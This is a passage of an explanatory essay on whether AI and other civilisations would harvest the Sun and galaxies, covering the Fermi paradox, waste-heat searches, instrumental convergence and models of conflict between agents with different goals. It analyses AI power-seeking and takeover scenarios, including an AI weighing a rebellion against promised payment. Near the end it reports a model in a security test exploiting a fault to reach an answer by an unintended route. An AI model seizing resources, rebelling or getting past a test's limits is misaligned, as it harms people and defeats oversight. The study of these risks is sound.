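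An AI that discounted the future at 3 per cent a year would rush to build collectors around the Sun and take little interest in anything further away. A star 100 light-years away would be worth at most 5 per cent as much to it as one it could use immediately. An AI that valued all future computation equally would want the galaxies as well, but it could spend a million years on precautions and lose only about 0.03 per cent of the total, provided no rival took the resources first. Under the aestivation argument, it would then store most of what it collected. If Bennett and colleagues are right, it could instead start computing at once, as long as it kept its waste heat.

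## Why the sky looks unused

If premises 1 to 4 hold for the solar system, they should hold around other stars too, because the physics and the raw materials are the same there. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that 75 per cent of the stars in our galaxy that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun. A civilisation that arose around one of them a billion years ago would have had time to put collectors around every star in the galaxy, yet astronomers have found no sign that any has. This is the Fermi paradox, named after a question that Enrico Fermi put to colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950: "Where are they?"

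The objection can be written as a product. The number of expanding civilisations we should expect to have noticed is

E = N × p × q

where N is the number of stars close enough to matter, p is the chance that a star produces a technological civilisation early enough, and q is the chance that such a civilisation expands in a way we would notice. If E were 3, the chance of seeing nobody would be e⁻³, or 5 per cent, so E is probably smaller than that. The case for abundance suggests that q is fairly large. If N is enormous, then p has to be tiny, or something is wrong with the case for abundance.

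### Millions of galaxies within range

Most discussions of the Fermi paradox count only the stars of the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their probe calculations to find how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now.

| Launch date | Galaxies within range at 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |
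| 2 billion years ago | 2.6 million | 9.6 million | 17 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 77 million | 245 million | 388 million |

By their figures, an average galaxy has about 3 × 10¹¹ stars. For a launch two billion years ago at half the speed of light, N is therefore about 8 × 10¹⁷, three million times the number of stars in the Milky Way. For E to stay below 3, fewer than one star in 2 × 10¹⁷ can have produced a civilisation that expands between galaxies.

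This sharper version of the puzzle depends on probes still working after flights of up to two billion years, which is the weakest part of the intergalactic plan. If no machine lasts that long, N includes only the stars in our own galaxy, and the puzzle returns to its older, milder form.

### Intelligent life may be extremely rare

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from mishandling uncertainty. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually rely on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Most people who use it put in one best guess for each factor, as if the guesses were certain.

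They show the effect with a toy example. Nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its average, 0.1, gives one chance in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance of an empty galaxy would be 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. A few low draws are enough to make the product tiny, and a calculation that uses only averages leaves out that possibility.

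The real factors are far less certain than those in the toy example. Nobody knows how often chemistry turns into life. Sandberg and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a distribution centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average number of civilisations in a galaxy like ours is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Sandberg and colleagues then update these results using several kinds of evidence.

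| Evidence | Probability that we are alone in the galaxy | In the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The width of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement, and a chemist who thought life began easily would choose a narrower range, which would bring the paradox back. But raising the median rate by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference to the result. This seems to be the best available answer, because it relies only on our ignorance about the origin of life, which everyone admits. It also doesn't affect the resource argument, since if we are alone, nobody else has a claim on the cosmic endowment.

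### Expansion may be hard or unwanted

If civilisations are common, something must stop practically all of them from expanding visibly. Stopping 99 per cent is not enough. If each of 1,000 civilisations has an independent 99 per cent chance of not expanding visibly, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000.

A physical barrier meets this requirement more easily than a preference does, since it would apply to everyone. Perhaps no machine can build an industry from an asteroid without help, or survive the trip between stars. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that theory gives no reason to expect such a barrier and that it would have to block every technology any species could invent. The consequences depend on what the barrier prevents. If it only prevents travel between galaxies, the Milky Way remains available. If it prevents self-replicating industry, even the Sun's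 output is out of reach.

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) favours "mundanity", the idea that other civilisations never reach the technology for projects on this scale, or never want them. Another common explanation is extinction, but civilisations would have to die out reliably before launching their first probes. Being destroyed by their own AI would not be enough, because, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out, the AI could then expand by itself.

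Expansion might also happen without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry could spread without capturing much starlight, so an unchanged sky would be evidence only against conspicuous expansion. It suggests looking for artefacts nearby, for example in images of the Moon. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise think that taking over the galaxy discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing so openly. A civilisation following the aestivation strategy, storing its resources until the universe cools, would also be hard to see. If any of these explanations is right, the resources exist, but some may already be claimed.

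### Others may be expanding beyond our view

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes that expanding civilisations, called "grabby", are common on the largest scales and that their light hasn't reached us yet. A grabby civilisation spreads at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and stops only when it meets another. No new civilisation like ours can arise independently inside its territory.

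Humanity seems to have appeared early. Suppose intelligent life requires n "hard steps", evolutionary changes that each take far longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. Since 95 per cent of stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by proposing that grabby civilisations will fill the universe before long, so any civilisation that arises independently must do so before then.

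The model has three inputs.

1. The number of hard steps comes from the Earth's history. If e steps occurred in a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, the typical gap between them, and the time left over at the end, should each be 5.4 / (e + 1) billion years. The Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left for complex life, which implies four steps. Life appeared within roughly 0.4 billion years, which implies twelve. They use six as a middle estimate for the power in the model, with a range of 3 to 12.
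2. The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from today's date. They treat humanity as a possible origin of one, so that our date is a typical one for such origins.
3. The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Suppose a civilisation starts to spread a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of space. At half of light speed, it arrives a billion years after its first light does, so observers here would have a billion years to see it coming. At 90 per cent of light speed, they would have 110 million. Fast expanders are therefore rarely visible to anyone they haven't already reached. The model strongly disfavours speeds below a third of light speed.

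With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Our descendants would meet one of them 200 million to 2 billion years from now, and each civilisation would end up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies.

We compare this with the cosmic endowment by volume, because published galaxy counts depend on the minimum size of galaxy included. Hanson and colleagues assume 7 × 10⁷ galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light-years). A civilisation's territory would then be 0.0014 to 0.43 cubic gigaparsecs, the volume of a sphere with a radius of 0.23 to 1.5 billion light-years. Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light-years encloses 540 cubic gigaparsecs. The next table applies each territory's share of that volume to Bostrom's total of 10⁸⁵ operations. It includes two scenarios from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which rebuilt the model with different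 assumptions.

| Scenario | Our share of the reachable universe | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 100% | 10⁸⁵ |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 150 grabby civilisations per observable universe | 31% | 3 × 10⁸⁴ |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 7,000 per observable universe | 0.1% | 10⁸² |
| Hanson and colleagues, largest territory | 0.08% | 8 × 10⁸¹ |
| Hanson and colleagues, smallest territory | 0.0003% | 3 × 10⁷⁹ |
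| The Milky Way only | One part in a billion | 10⁷⁶ |

Rivals could therefore reduce the total by between 0.5 and 5.5 orders of magnitude. Even the smallest territory would have a few thousand times the Milky Way's output, and the estimates for the solar system and the galaxy would not change.

Rivals would also increase the loss from delay. If two civilisations expand towards each other at half of light speed, a year's delay by one moves their eventual border a quarter of a light-year towards it. A territory 0.23 billion light-years in radius that lost this much on every side would shrink by about one part in 300 million for each year of delay. That is about sixteen times the loss from cosmic expansion alone, but a million-year delay would still lose only about 0.3 per cent of the territory.

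How much weight the model deserves depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support complex life. If they can't, humanity is not especially early and there is no need for a deadline. Center on Long-Term Risk finds that the answer also depends on how one reasons from one's own existence. One rule favours theories with more observers like us, and it makes other grabby civilisations in our future almost certain. Another rule treats us as a random sample of the civilisations that exist. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the second rule, but when Center on Long-Term Risk applied it, it found about an 85 per cent chance that we will meet nobody. Because the method is so disputed, the shares in the table are better read as a range of possibilities than as forecasts.

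### Searches for waste heat

Astronomers have followed Dyson's suggestion and looked for waste heat, which would appear as excess infrared light from a star or galaxy. The large surveys rely on WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the sky at wavelengths up to 22 micrometres. An early search of about 100,000 galaxies found none with a civilisation using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. This limit was loose because warm dust also glows in the infrared.

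In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole together, from ultraviolet to infrared, to tell swarms from dust. A swarm dims the starlight by as much as it adds in heat, and unlike dust, it doesn't redden the light of glowing gas. They tested the method by adding artificial swarms to the data, and could detect ones that captured 4 to 5 per cent of the light in galaxies with little star formation. They found no swarms in the 129 real galaxies. For the quiet galaxies without a dominant active black hole, the typical upper limit was 0.3 per cent of the starlight. Because the sample is small, it can only show that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their light.

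Curtis and colleagues describe a much larger search, in which Brian Lacki checked about three million galaxies in 2016 for any that were completely enclosed and barely warmer than the cosmic background, and found none. Lacki later pointed out that a civilisation might prefer small stars, which last longest. Since a few bright stars produce most of a galaxy's light, the civilisation could enclose a great many small ones and leave the galaxy's total light almost unchanged.

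Within our own galaxy, the best-known candidates come from Project Hephaistos, run from Uppsala University. In 2024 it reported that seven of about five million stars, all within 1,000 light-years, had infrared light resembling that of a partial Dyson swarm. All seven are M dwarfs, which are small, dim, red stars. The best-fitting swarms would have captured 7 to 17 per cent of each star's light, at temperatures between 100 and 275 K. (A separate search that year produced 54 candidates, according to *A Less Terrifying Universe?*.)

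Other astronomers soon suggested that the infrared came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. WISE blurs together anything within about six arcseconds at 12 micrometres, and radio telescopes found emission close to several of the candidates, which is unusual for M dwarfs. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used 2025 observations from the James Webb Space Telescope to explain two of the seven candidates. Each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away on the sky, and the galaxy emits nearly all the excess infrared. A swarm at the fitted temperature would lie within a hundredth of an arcsecond of its star, far too close for the telescope to separate the two.

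The original team had expected few such coincidences because it did not account for a selection effect. It put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a star at 1.2 in 100,000 and applied this to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives 60 cases. That is too high, since other checks would have removed many of them, but it shows that seven chance alignments would not be surprising.

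The other five remain unconfirmed. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined all seven stars and three similar ones. They found ordinary M dwarfs with no sign of being young, which might have explained a disc of dust. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough to account for all seven original candidates. In September 2026, *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) reported another small star whose excess passed every check of the WISE data. Warm dust or a hidden galaxy could still explain the excess, and only a sharper infrared spectrum is likely to identify the cause.

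None of these surveys would find a cold swarm. An object at 300 K emits most strongly at about 10 micrometres, but one at 10 K peaks at about 290 micrometres, far beyond WISE's range. Finding the cold swarms that Garrett proposes would take searches at submillimetre wavelengths.

### How long an abandoned swarm lasts

A swarm may also disappear soon after its builders do. Lacki's *Ground to Dust* calculates that unsteered collectors start to collide after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the star that the swarm covers. That is about three months for a swarm that covers the whole Sun from Mercury's distance, and ten years for one that covers a tenth of it from the Earth's distance. Each collision at orbital speed produces fragments that destroy more collectors, so the whole swarm is soon destroyed. Carefully arranged orbits delay the first collisions, but the pull of planets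 or companion stars can make the orbits cross within some millions of years.

This weakens the evidence from searches of single stars. Suppose a typical swarm lasts a million years, including the time its builders maintain it. In a galaxy ten billion years old, an observer looking at a star that once had a swarm has about one chance in 10,000 of looking while the swarm is there. Even if one in 500 of the five million Hephaistos stars had once had a swarm, we should expect only about one swarm to exist now. But abandonment doesn't explain the absence of a civilisation that keeps spreading, because such a civilisation would still be maintaining its newer swarms after the old ones had gone.

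### How much the silence counts against each premise

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg and colleagues put the probability that we are alone in the observable universe at 38 per cent, rising to 85 per cent once we learn that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy. If we are alone, our part of the galaxy is certain to be unsettled, so by Bayes' rule the overall chance of finding it unsettled was 0.38 / 0.85, or 45 per cent. That assumes settlement is possible. If it is impossible, the chance is 100 per cent. The observation therefore multiplies the odds that settlement is impossible by roughly 1 / 0.45, or 2.2. Someone who began with a 10 per cent suspicion that premise 3 or 4 was false should raise it to about 20 per cent.

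Someone more confident that life is common should react more strongly. If they gave an unsettled galaxy only one chance in a thousand, the same 10 per cent suspicion would rise to 99 per cent.

We can't use the silence to test premises 3, 4 and 5 separately, because it limits only the product p × q, and q combines all three. A galaxy in which nobody can build collectors looks the same as one in which nobody can leave home, or nobody wants to. The silence also barely changes our estimate of q if p is much more uncertain. Suppose p could be anywhere from 1 to 10⁻⁵⁰, with each order of magnitude equally likely, and the product has to be below 10⁻¹⁸. Then 32 of the 50 orders of magnitude for p remain possible if every civilisation expands, and 35 remain if only one in a thousand does. The silence therefore favours the lower value of q by a ratio of only 35 to 32.

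Better knowledge of p would change this. Sandberg and colleagues find that their conclusion would fail if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps, from planet formation to intelligence, to less than seven orders of magnitude. Evidence that life had begun independently on Mars would greatly reduce that uncertainty. Finding another civilisation in our galaxy would weaken the expansion forecast more, because in the grabby aliens model we should expect at least one other to have ever existed here only if fewer than about one civilisation in ten thousand goes on to expand. But a single confirmed Dyson swarm would show that premise 3 is true.

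## Which goals make an agent expand, and when abundance ends conflict

The empty sky gives little evidence about premise 5, that some agent will want the resources of space and be able to take them. The case that some agent will want them rests on an argument about goals. Goals also affect whether an agent can take them, because an agent that is easy to satisfy has less reason to fight anyone over sunlight.

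### Why resources help with almost any goal

An AI that wants to cure diseases and an AI that wants to make paperclips both need energy, materials and computers. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources whatever their designers built them for, unless the design counteracted this tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea instrumental convergence. His thesis is that agents with very different final goals (things they want for their own sake) will share some instrumental goals (things they want as a means), including survival, better technology and more resources.

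The argument applies even to an AI that cares only about its home planet. It could use distant matter to build computers that work out better plans for the planet, or defences to protect it. Once a single self-replicating probe works, expanding further takes almost no effort, so even a tiny benefit justifies it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds another motive: an agent that disperses copies of itself is less vulnerable to the loss of any one of them.

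Even an AI that discounts the future at 3 per cent a year might expand beyond the solar system. At that rate, a star's entire future output is worth about 34 years of its output today. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, sending a 30-gram replicator to another star at a tenth of light speed would take less energy than the Sun emits in four trillionths of a second. A star like the Sun would be worth more than that to the AI even if its energy became available only 1,600 years after launch, so the AI would have reason to send probes up to 160 light-years. Colonies could then launch probes of their own. Bostrom points out that discounting reduces the present value of the resources used in those later launches as much as it reduces the value of their benefits.

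Bostrom also names exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't build probes without using a lot of resources, and an agent that starts late may find that rivals have already taken everything.

### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show that AI will pursue power almost regardless of the harm to others, not just that power would be useful to it.

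This objection is weaker against expansion into space than against a takeover of the Earth. If we are alone in the galaxy, nobody owns its other stars, so an AI with ordinary scruples might refuse to rob a bank but still build energy collectors around one of those stars.

Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove that AI will seek power. The best known is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which compares choices that leave many future states open with choices that leave few, such as being shut down. Across all the ways of shuffling rewards among the states, at least as many favour the choice with more options as favour the other. In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would choose Dreamland. Either this gives designers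 an easy way to make AI safe, or counting shuffled rewards doesn't predict behaviour. Training selects an AI's goals, so there is no reason to expect them to be a random shuffle.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He shows that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to prefer more power, if power means the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes. But many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first option, which makes a good result certain instead of 92 per cent likely. An agent that likes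 only one should take the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of success instead of 11.

Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict little in a world of many competing powers, and more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Gallow also studied agents with random desires, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and found that such agents, if rational, tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and preserve their desires. Tarsney notes that Gallow does not include power-seeking among these tendencies.

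There is little direct evidence about trained systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. That shows some understanding of morality, but a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do with real power. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests that training may instead reinforce a habit of acquiring resources, because AI systems will need to do so to complete many of their training tasks.

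Instrumental convergence gives good reason to think that many agents would take free resources if they had no objection to doing so. It doesn't establish how much they would give up or risk for more, which depends on how quickly extra resources lose value to them.

### Satiable and unsatiable goals

A satiable goal is one that limited resources can fulfil almost completely. For an unsatiable goal, each further unit of resources is worth about as much as the last. Economists describe this difference with a utility function, U, which gives the value an agent places on each amount of resources. Here are three simple ones, where P is the power the agent controls.

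- **Saturating:** U = 1 − e^(−P/k), where k sets how much the goal needs. If k is 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, a hundred times what humanity uses now, 10¹⁶ watts fulfils the goal to 99.3 per cent.
- **Logarithmic:** U = ln(P/h), where h is a reference amount, here humanity's present 2 × 10¹³ watts. Every doubling is worth the same, so the agent always wants more, but each extra watt is worth less than the one before.
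- **Linear:** U = P. Doubling the power doubles the value, at any scale.

Giving everyone alive a comfortable life is a satiable goal. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives another example, an AI's wish for a high score from whoever grades its work. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible is insatiable, and so are some human moral views. For example, a utilitarian who counts every future life equally will value a second galaxy about as much as the first. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* compares a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" with a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few centuries. It acknowledges that the safe choice is intuitively appealing but concludes that this intuition is mistaken.

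### Dividing the Sun's output

Suppose two parties could each accept a guaranteed share of the Sun's output or fight for all of it. One party wins with probability p. The fight destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the loser is left with h, the power humanity uses today. If S is the Sun's output, the party should accept a share s when

U(s × S) ≥ p × U((1 − d) × S) + (1 − p) × U(h)

The table gives the smallest share it would accept, as a fraction of the Sun's output.

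| Goal | Even odds, no damage | Even odds, half the prize destroyed | 90% chance of winning, no damage | 99% chance of winning, no damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Logarithmic | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.047 | 0.74 |
| Saturating | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At even odds, the party with the logarithmic goal would settle for less than a millionth of the Sun's output, because that is still four million times what humanity uses. The smallest share it would accept rises steeply once it is almost sure to win. If losing meant having no power at all, the party would accept any share rather than take the slightest risk, because the logarithm falls without limit as power approaches zero. The party with the saturating goal would settle for a tiny share even if it were 99 per cent sure of winning.

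These figures assume that the share is certain to arrive. Forethought works through a case in which it isn't. An AI has a saturating goal, with U = 1 − e^(−0.01w) for w dollars, and a 50 per cent chance of seizing everything in a rebellion. It thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it. It prefers the payment if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)) > 0.5

which holds from about $394. An AI with a linear goal and the same doubts would want 98 per cent of the universe. But if the first AI thought payment even slightly less likely than victory, no sum would be large enough. Forethought therefore accepts that such payments won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain it would win.

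### Drexler's case for sharing

Eric Drexler, whose molecular computer appeared earlier, has long argued that abundance can turn rivals into partners. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. The name comes from the term "Pareto improvement" in economics, which means a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. One side can gain only at the other's expense when resources are fixed, but a thousandfold increase can make both sides vastly richer, and fighting would put that gain at risk.

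We can test this with two parties that start with equal resources and have logarithmic goals. Each can take half of the enlarged total for certain, or gamble on getting 90 per cent of it and keep only its starting resources if it fails. If G is the factor by which the total grows, the gamble is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above

ln(G) / ln(1.8 × G)

The figure is 41 per cent with 50 per cent growth, so greed is tempting, and 92 per cent with thousandfold growth. It is 98 per cent if the total grows from humanity's present power to the Sun's whole output.

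*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a later essay version of the argument published by AI Prospects, concedes in a note that on a logarithmic curve, the difference in value between a 50 per cent share and a 90 per cent share is the same however large the total is. It argues that people who are about to become enormously rich care less about a further doubling than the curve implies. That is plausible for people, but the calculation above doesn't depend on it, because there greed loses its appeal when the parties have much more to lose.

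The essay also notes that people can share information without using it up, so a civilisation that mostly wants knowledge or entertainment has less to fight over. But two computers can't use the same joule of sunlight.

Abundance does much less to reduce conflict when agents have linear goals. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the United States should offer to share the benefits of advanced AI, because 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. That is true for a government with satiable or logarithmic goals. An agent with a linear goal values the two equally, however large the pie is.

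### When unsatiable agents would still make a deal

Two agents with linear goals may still prefer to share the Sun's output if fighting would destroy a fraction d of it. The first will accept a share of at least p₁ × (1 − d) and the second at least p₂ × (1 − d), where p₁ and p₂ are their estimates of their own chances of winning. If they agree on the odds, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, so their minimum shares add up to 1 − d. If war would destroy a tenth of the output, avoiding it leaves them that tenth to divide on top of their minimum shares.

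Overconfidence can remove this gain. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the two together require 140 per cent of what would survive a war. No division satisfies both unless a war would destroy at least 29 per cent of the prize.

They also have to trust each other for as long as the deal matters. Forethought warns that an AI given a share of the Sun's output might soon be able to use it to seize the rest. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their own goals could adopt a final goal of keeping their commitments and let others verify the change. This would be a stronger guarantee than any treaty between humans, but nobody yet knows how to inspect an AI's goals that reliably. Without such a check, the deal would have to leave each side strong enough at every stage of growth to deter the other from cheating.

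### Satiable goals that still lead to expansion

A limited goal doesn't always produce limited behaviour. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it counted them correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps testing them. Each test adds less certainty than the last, but if resources are free and the AI has nothing else to do, it will keep acquiring them to run more tests.

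Such an AI would hardly ever find it worthwhile to fight for those resources. If each round of testing removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the chance of an error after twelve rounds is one in a trillion. All further tests together then can't be worth more than a trillionth of the goal's value, so a fight that carried a larger risk of losing the paperclips wouldn't be worthwhile. A small penalty for using resources, or a weak second goal that needed the same computers, would also be enough to stop the testing.

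The calculation changes if another agent is the main threat to the goal. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the paperclips and attacking first carries only a 0.1 per cent risk, the AI should attack, even though it has no use for the rival's resources. Abundance doesn't prevent this conflict, because the motive is security.

An agent may also have a mixture of goals. Redwood Research warns that if 90 per cent of an AI's motivation can be satisfied with few resources and 10 per cent is ambitious, satisfying the first part may leave the ambitious part to determine its behaviour. We can model this AI with a weight of 0.9 on a saturating goal and 0.1 on a linear one. If a failed attempt to take everything would leave both goals unsatisfied, the AI accepts a small share as long as its chance of winning is below 90 per cent. At 95 per cent it wants half of the Sun's output, and at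 99 per cent it wants nine tenths. If it could fail and still keep enough to satisfy the saturating goal, that goal would not restrain it, and it would gamble exactly as an agent with a purely linear goal would.

### Goals that depend on relative position

Some agents care about how much they have relative to others. If two parties each value only their share of the total, multiplying the total by a thousand makes neither of them better off. If each has an even chance of winning a conflict, each wants at least half of the total, as an agent with a linear goal would.

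Status goals can make conflict harder to avoid than linear goals do. If two parties have even odds of winning a war that would destroy half of the Sun's collectors, a party with a linear goal will accept a settlement that gives it 25 per cent of them, because it would win that much on average by fighting. A party that cares only about its relative position will still insist on 50 per cent, because the winner would own everything that remains. Destruction deters such a party only if it threatens something else the party values, such as its own survival.

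Agents that care only about their rank relative to others have no need to expand if nobody else does. An agreement to stay at today's level of energy use would suit them as well as one that divided the Sun's output equally, provided that each could check what the other was building. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that abundance reduces rivalry over status because large gaps in wealth become compatible with a high standard of living for everyone. That helps people who want comfort as well as rank, but the essay accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

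### How a few expanders could come to own most resources

If the resources of space are open to anyone, a few agents that want to expand would be enough to cause expansion on a vast scale, even if critics such as Thorstad are right to doubt that most AI systems will want so much power. Suppose agents with insatiable goals control a millionth of the power humanity now uses and double their power every year, while everyone else's stays the same. They match everyone else combined after 20 years and have 99 per cent of the total after 27. After 64 years they use nearly all of the Sun's output. The others still have as much power as they started with, but it is now one part in 19 trillion of the total. Starting with a billionth instead of a millionth delays this by only ten years.

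The chance that such agents exist depends on how many different kinds of AI people build. If each of 1,000 independently designed systems has a 1 per cent chance of having an insatiable goal, at least one will almost certainly have one. A thousand copies of a single system together carry only a 1 per cent risk, because they all share the same goals.

Risk aversion would make the imbalance worse. Forethought proposes training AI systems to place rapidly diminishing value on extra resources, partly because they would then avoid risky investments and find it almost impossible to grow rich enough to take over. This would make each such AI safer, but in open competition these systems would lose ground to ones that take more risks. *How to Make the Future Better* predicts that digital beings will outnumber humans because they can copy themselves much faster than humans can reproduce. An AI that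 wanted more copies of itself could come to dominate the population even if hardly anyone had chosen to build it.

This selection depends on a supply of unclaimed resources. *How to Make the Future Better* says it is reasonably likely that whoever first seizes resources in space will keep them, and suggests allowing large claims only with international agreement. Agents with satiable goals would have good reason to support such rules, or to claim a reserve for their own security before the expanders reached it.

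Ownership might not stay evenly spread even with property rights. An agent that owned half the Sun's output but needed only 10¹⁶ watts for its goal would get almost nothing from the rest, so it might sell the surplus cheaply to an expander in return for protection or a more secure supply. Both sides would gain without fighting. But most of the Sun's output would then belong to agents with insatiable goals, and everyone else would keep their small shares only as long as those agents chose not to take them.

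## Would an AI with access to the Sun leave the Earth alone?

Some supporters of rapid AI development, who often call themselves effective accelerationists, find the size of the solar system reassuring. The Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light and makes up about three millionths of the solar system's mass. These supporters argue that an AI that had everything else would gain almost nothing by taking the Earth too, so it would have no reason to hurt us for it. The AI wouldn't have to be kind, as long as it had no grudge against us and could find what it needed elsewhere.

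The Earth's small share of the solar system's mass is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly all the rest is hydrogen and helium, and the Earth has about half of the rock and metal in the inner solar system. A builder could still do without the Earth, since the Moon has more than enough mass for a thin-film swarm, and Venus could supply the material for even a heavy shell running at room temperature if two thirds of the planet were usable.

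### Yudkowsky's reply

The best-known answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had $170 billion. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77, and he won't send a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. He might buy a $77 biscuit, but mainly because he wanted it, not because he was rich. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion purchases, and any particular thing he could have bought would probably not be among them.

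People who think humans could pay for the sunlight often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Without trade, making 30 hot dogs and 30 buns takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both can still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

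Both countries do better than they would alone. But the calculation assumes that both survive and keep their land. Freedonia might do better still by seizing Sylvania, and the weaker party might not earn enough from trade to live on. When cars arrived, for example, many horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

A rough calculation supports Yudkowsky here. If an AI turned a third of the Earth's sunlight into electricity and ran chips at 10¹² FLOP per joule, it would get 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP per second. Eight billion human brains total about a seventh of that if each performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, and about a 70,000th if each performs 10¹⁴. People would have to sell something that the AI valued more than all that computation and couldn't make for itself.

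The reply also assumes that some AI will want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to produce one, because a company whose AI settled for a kilowatt would consider it a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1-preview was assigned to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found another fault, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer. This is good evidence that the model persisted at an assigned task, but we can infer little from it about how much sunlight a future system would want.

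An AI that cared about people would spare us, and Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise. It wouldn't need a large solar system to do so, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### The version in the 2025 book

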